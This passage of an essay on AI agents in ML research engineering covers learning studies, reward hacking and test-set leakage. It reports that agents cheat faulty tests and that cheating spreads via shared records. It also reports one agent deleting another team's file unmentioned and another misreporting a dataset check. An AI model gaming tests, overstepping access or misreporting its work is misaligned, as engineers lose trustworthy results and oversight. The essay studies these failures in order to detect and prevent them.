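The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. The 86% comes from only two people. Participants also chose their own approach, and stronger engineers may have been more inclined to ask good questions. A second trial could show whether the approach itself affects scores by telling half the participants to ask for explanations and the other half to delegate.

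Other studies have a similar problem with self-selection. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practice.

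The Trio result probably applies to tensor debugging, but only if engineers working without AI also run checks that reveal silent bugs. Participants without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned by resolving them. A broadcasting bug gives a newcomer no error to resolve, so someone who writes one by hand may learn no more than someone whose agent writes it.

When a check fails, what the engineer learns depends on how they use the agent. If the loss has levelled off and the engineer only asks for a fix, the agent may reshape the predictions and the loss will fall. The program then works, but the engineer might not recognise the symptom next time. An engineer who first writes down possible causes, then asks why the loss stopped at that value, could learn that it equals the variance of the targets, which is a clue to this bug in any model. This takes a few minutes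 longer, about the same extra time that people in the Trio trial spent when they generated code and then asked about it.

The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial can't show whether the difference lasts. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, which is far weaker than a current agent. Someone using an agent that builds the whole program has even fewer chances to learn by accident.

### When a passing result is weak evidence

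Checking takes up more of the job, partly because there is more output and partly because agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it, and told them not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could read a record of their teammates' work that showed a cheat that had passed the tests.

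The cheat spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass. An engineer who runs a team of agents should therefore refuse to merge such code and also remove it from anything the other agents can read.

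Some other precautions follow from the experiments:

- Don't tell agents that passing the visible tests is enough. With that one sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did when their shared record was empty.
- Start a new agent for the next task. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, but only 39% of fresh agents did so when they received just the first agent's notes. The rate without an earlier cheat was 32%.
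- Warn the agents early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 others cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had accepted a cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

The percentages won't apply directly to other work, because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even with the same model, cheating in networks of 256 agents spread widely on one problem and not at all on another.

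Differences between models are just as large in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't mention it.

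Even a cheating rate of 0.8% can matter a lot when a team looks only at its best results. If an honest attempt has a 2% chance of producing a large improvement and every cheat appears to produce one, 1,000 runs at that rate will yield about 20 honest successes and 8 false ones, so 29% of the impressive results will be false. At a cheating rate of 4.1%, the share is 68%. Gray Swan's scenarios may prompt more cheating than everyday tasks do, but the calculation is still a good reason to check the most impressive results most carefully.

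Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. An engineer could similarly leave a file of deliberately wrong answers where the agent has no reason to look. If the agent's answers match the file, it has been copying. Security engineers already use decoys like this to detect intruders.

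### An improvement from a leaked test

An agent's results can also be false when it isn't trying to cheat. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve a small model's mathematics, measured on a 500-question test. The model starts with 310 right answers (62%). Overnight, the agent adds a public collection of worked problems to the training data and reports 355 right answers (71%). Three new seeds give nearly the same score, and a paired comparison shows that the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

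But the collection contains 120 of the test questions, many of them slightly reworded:

| Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 in the new training data | 74 (62%) | 118 (98%) |
| 380 others | 236 (62%) | 237 (62%) |
| All 500 | 310 (62%) | 355 (71%) |

The model has memorised answers and is no better at mathematics. Training with new seeds can't reveal this because every run uses the same leaked questions. The statistics are also correct, since the model does score higher on this test.

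The engineer can search the training data for the test questions, but a careless search can miss many of them. If the agent looks only for exact copies, it might find 40 of the 120. The model would still get 315 of the remaining 460 right, or 68%, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that most of the gain was real. A search for shared phrases would find more of the reworded questions. The engineer should also look at how the agent searched, because the MATS participant's agent reported checking a dataset when it had only looked for a few likely words.

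Testing the model on new questions is more direct. The engineer can write 200 of them, or change the numbers in existing ones and work out the new answers. The model should keep most of its 9-point gain if it has learned mathematics, and lose it if it has memorised answers. The engineer can also remove only the overlapping problems and retrain. If the score returns to 62%, the leak explains the gain. Removing the whole collection would be less informative, because the score would fall whether the collection had taught mathematics or leaked answers.

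A related problem is what NIST calls "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task with information from outside its intended setting. The engineer can keep the final test on a machine the agent can't read, which would stop it from opening the answers directly but wouldn't remove any copies in a public dataset. A software engineer already knows how to set up the permissions and write a search for copies, but is less used to suspecting a leak when the code works, runs with different seeds give similar results, and the result is what everyone hoped for.

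### Whether agents narrow the gap

Agents may make the move into research engineering easier by supplying machine-learning knowledge on demand. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do, and 36.9% described work they couldn't do before. Much of what software engineers lack is easy to supply this way. Someone whose loss becomes NaN can ask an agent for likely causes and learn within a minute that a softmax should subtract the largest score before exponentiating. Rahtz might have saved a couple of months if an agent had suggested checking that his images were normalised.

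However, people who can already judge the output may benefit more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This doesn't prove that expertise caused the difference, because experts may have chosen tasks that were easier to delegate. But it fits the view of MATS's interviewees that AI tools raise the standard newcomers must meet, and Choudhuri's conclusion that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

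Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different skills. Agents reduce the value of remembering library functions, writing standard training loops and knowing common fixes. They help less with a fault that nobody suspects, because the engineer doesn't ask about it and the agent may not mention it. So a newcomer with an agent can now get a result much sooner than before without being much better at judging whether it is correct. This could change if most agents became as reliable at reporting problems as Claude Opus 5.5 was with Vaid's faulty test.

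A more direct test would extend the planted-bug study suggested earlier, which compares software engineers with machine-learning specialists. Researchers would add faults such as a leaked test set and let a random half of each group use agents. They should measure whether each person's conclusion was correct, because measuring speed would reward people who quickly accepted a false improvement. If specialists without agents were right 70% of the time and software engineers 40%, the gap would be 30 points. If agents raised those scores to 85% and 75%, the gap would shrink to 10 points. If specialists rose to 90% with agents and software engineers stayed at 40%, it would grow to 50.

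Such a trial would need about 200 independent conclusions in each of the four groups, or nearly 800 in all, to detect a 20-point change in the gap 80% of the time. Each person could do several tasks, but the total would then have to be higher because conclusions from the same person aren't fully independent. Researchers should also retest participants some months later with agents and a different kind of fault, since an engineer who has learned only to look for leaked tests may still miss a broken baseline.
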